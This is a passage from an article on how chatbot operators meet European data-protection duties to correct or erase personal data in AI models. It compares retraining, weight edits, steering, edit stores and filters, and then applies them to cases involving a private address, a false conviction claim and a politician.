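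OpenAI weighs several factors in each request, including the person's role in public life, the age and sensitivity of the information, its effect on the person and the public's interest in it. No single factor is decisive. For disputed facts, the company relies on the evidence sent with the request and says it cannot investigate independently. A court decision can help, but someone who was never prosecuted has none to send, and might have to obtain an extract from the criminal register to disprove something a chatbot made up.

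The form promises only to stop information from appearing in answers, not to remove it from the model. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) says the company will consider correction requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

Anthropic acknowledges that its training data incidentally contain personal data and that people may object or ask for erasure or correction. In a privacy policy clause that ConductAtlas reproduces, the company promises a "reasonable effort" to correct inaccurate personal data in Claude's answers but warns that this may not always be possible for technical reasons. Google's privacy page for Gemini has entries on how to object or have inaccurate data in answers corrected, and on content removal (Google, 2026). Google already offered people in the EU a similar route two and a half years earlier (Google, 2024).

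Neither OpenAI's form nor Anthropic's clause specifies whether the company would use a filter, an edit or something else, so someone whose request succeeds can't tell whether the model still contains the information. Operators could fix this with little effort by following the CNIL's recommendation to explain how they have responded.

### Five methods against five tests

The table compares the methods, using the experimental results described earlier. Separate edit stores, such as INLAY or a set of records for retrieval, hold corrections outside the model's weights.

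| Method | Stops the statement | Supplies the correct one | Removes the data | Can be verified | Reaches copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Usually, if the training data caused it | Only if the model learns it from the new data | Yes, if the operator finds every relevant text | Partly, from the training records | Only if holders replace their model |
| Weight edits | Often for the edited question, less often for others | Yes, for simple facts | No, traces often remain | Partly, with the weights before and after | New copies yes, old ones no |
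| Steering | Sometimes | Rarely | No | Only in the operator's own system | No |
| Separate edit stores | When the program recognises the question | Yes, including longer explanations | No | The entry is easy to check, its use less so | Only if the store goes with the model |
| Filters | Reliably for a name, less so for a claim | No | No | Only by questioning the product | No |

Approximate unlearning would score much like weight edits, except that it does not supply a correct statement.

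No method passes all five tests, so an operator would often have to combine several. Only retraining gives any confidence that the data has been erased. Under the CNIL's guidance, a filter can be an acceptable response even though it deletes nothing, because the guidance allows for cases where deletion is disproportionate. Graßhoff and colleagues are more sceptical of filters because people often get around them, and see little role for them except as an emergency measure when every other option would be disproportionate.

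A store that works reliably could satisfy the duty of correction in Article 16 if the model's answers count as personal data but its weights do not. If the weights count too, the operator would need to argue that changing them would be disproportionate or that the added record is an adequate correction. No court seems to have decided this.

### An address, a conviction and a politician

Suppose a model can reproduce Jane Doe's home address from an old web page in its training data. She is a private individual, and she wants the model to reveal nothing about where she lives. Replacing the address with a correct new one would defeat the purpose, and replacing it with an invented one could send a stalker to a stranger's door. The risk to her is high and the public has hardly any interest in the information, so the balance clearly favours her.

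General rules work well here because addresses have a recognisable form and the operator needs no list of names. OpenAI says it trains its models to decline requests for private details such as addresses. Such rules can also block useful answers, such as the address of a doctor's practice, so the operator has to test for this. For a more lasting solution, the operator can search the training data for the address and leave the texts that contain it out of the next training run. The search should find most of these texts, because a street address is nearly as distinctive as an email address.

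If the chatbot searches the web, the operator also has to keep the old page out of the chatbot's results. The page stays online until the website removes it. If the operator has published the weights, a filter in its own product doesn't protect Jane Doe when someone runs a downloaded copy. Editing the weights so that the model refuses to give her address could partly protect her in new downloads until a retrained version is ready, although determined users might still recover it.

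Blocking Anna Weber's name would not help her, because she wants people to learn that she reported on the harbour fraud. The false claim that she was convicted needs a different response. There is no public interest in that claim, and its seriousness counts strongly in her favour under the CNIL's balance.

The operator could first filter out the accusation while it checks Weber's evidence, which would also help it meet a request to restrict the data under Article 18. It could then add a record to a separate store, saying that Weber covered the trial and that the court convicted Paul Krug. Adding the record takes very little time, so the operator should be able to meet the one-month limit. The record should contain enough about Weber to distinguish her from the dentist, and the operator should test it with questions about both her and the trial. If other companies run the weights, editing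 the weights would at least include the correction in new copies.

Retraining, which the CNIL considers the most effective technique, may not work for Weber because the training data may contain no false text to delete. Retraining could help if the developer added clear, accurate texts about her role, but the developer would still have to test whether the new model repeats the old claim.

A politician who asks to be erased completely from a model has the weakest case. The CNIL gives the example of a model that correctly informs people about the roles of public figures. The operator may in principle refuse a public figure's request for erasure if retraining the model would be very expensive.

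The example combines two reasons for refusal that should be kept separate, cost and the public's interest in knowing who governed them. Cost could stop being a reason if somebody found a cheap way to delete a person from a model, and name filters are already cheap. The public interest would remain, so an operator should base its refusal on that interest and on Article 17's exception for freedom of expression and information, neither of which depends on the technology available.

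In the 2014 *Google Spain* case, the Court of Justice dealt with a similar conflict over search engines. It held that a person's role in public life can give the public an overriding interest in finding information about them. Christakis argues that this balance should also apply to chatbots. If anything, it should protect the public more strongly there. When a search engine grants a request, it removes pages from the results for the person's name, but people can still find them by searching for the election or the scandal. Completely removing the politician from a model would also make its answers about the election and the scandal incomplete.

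The refusal should cover only what the public has reason to know. Christakis maintains that a company must still make every reasonable effort to remove false information about a public figure. The politician can therefore demand that a wrong date of birth be corrected, and may well succeed in having a home address or a medical detail unrelated to their office removed. Cases are harder when the public's interest in the information changes over time. A minor scandal from 30 years ago may no longer matter if the person left politics soon afterwards, but it may matter again if they run for office, so an operator would have to be able to reverse a removal. Reversal is easy with a filter or a stored correction but hard with a retrained model.

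The company that runs the chatbot is the first to decide whether to grant a request, and its incentives favor granting it. A politician can complain to a data protection authority if the company refuses, but if it wrongly agrees, voters are unlikely to notice that something is missing, and nobody has to tell them.
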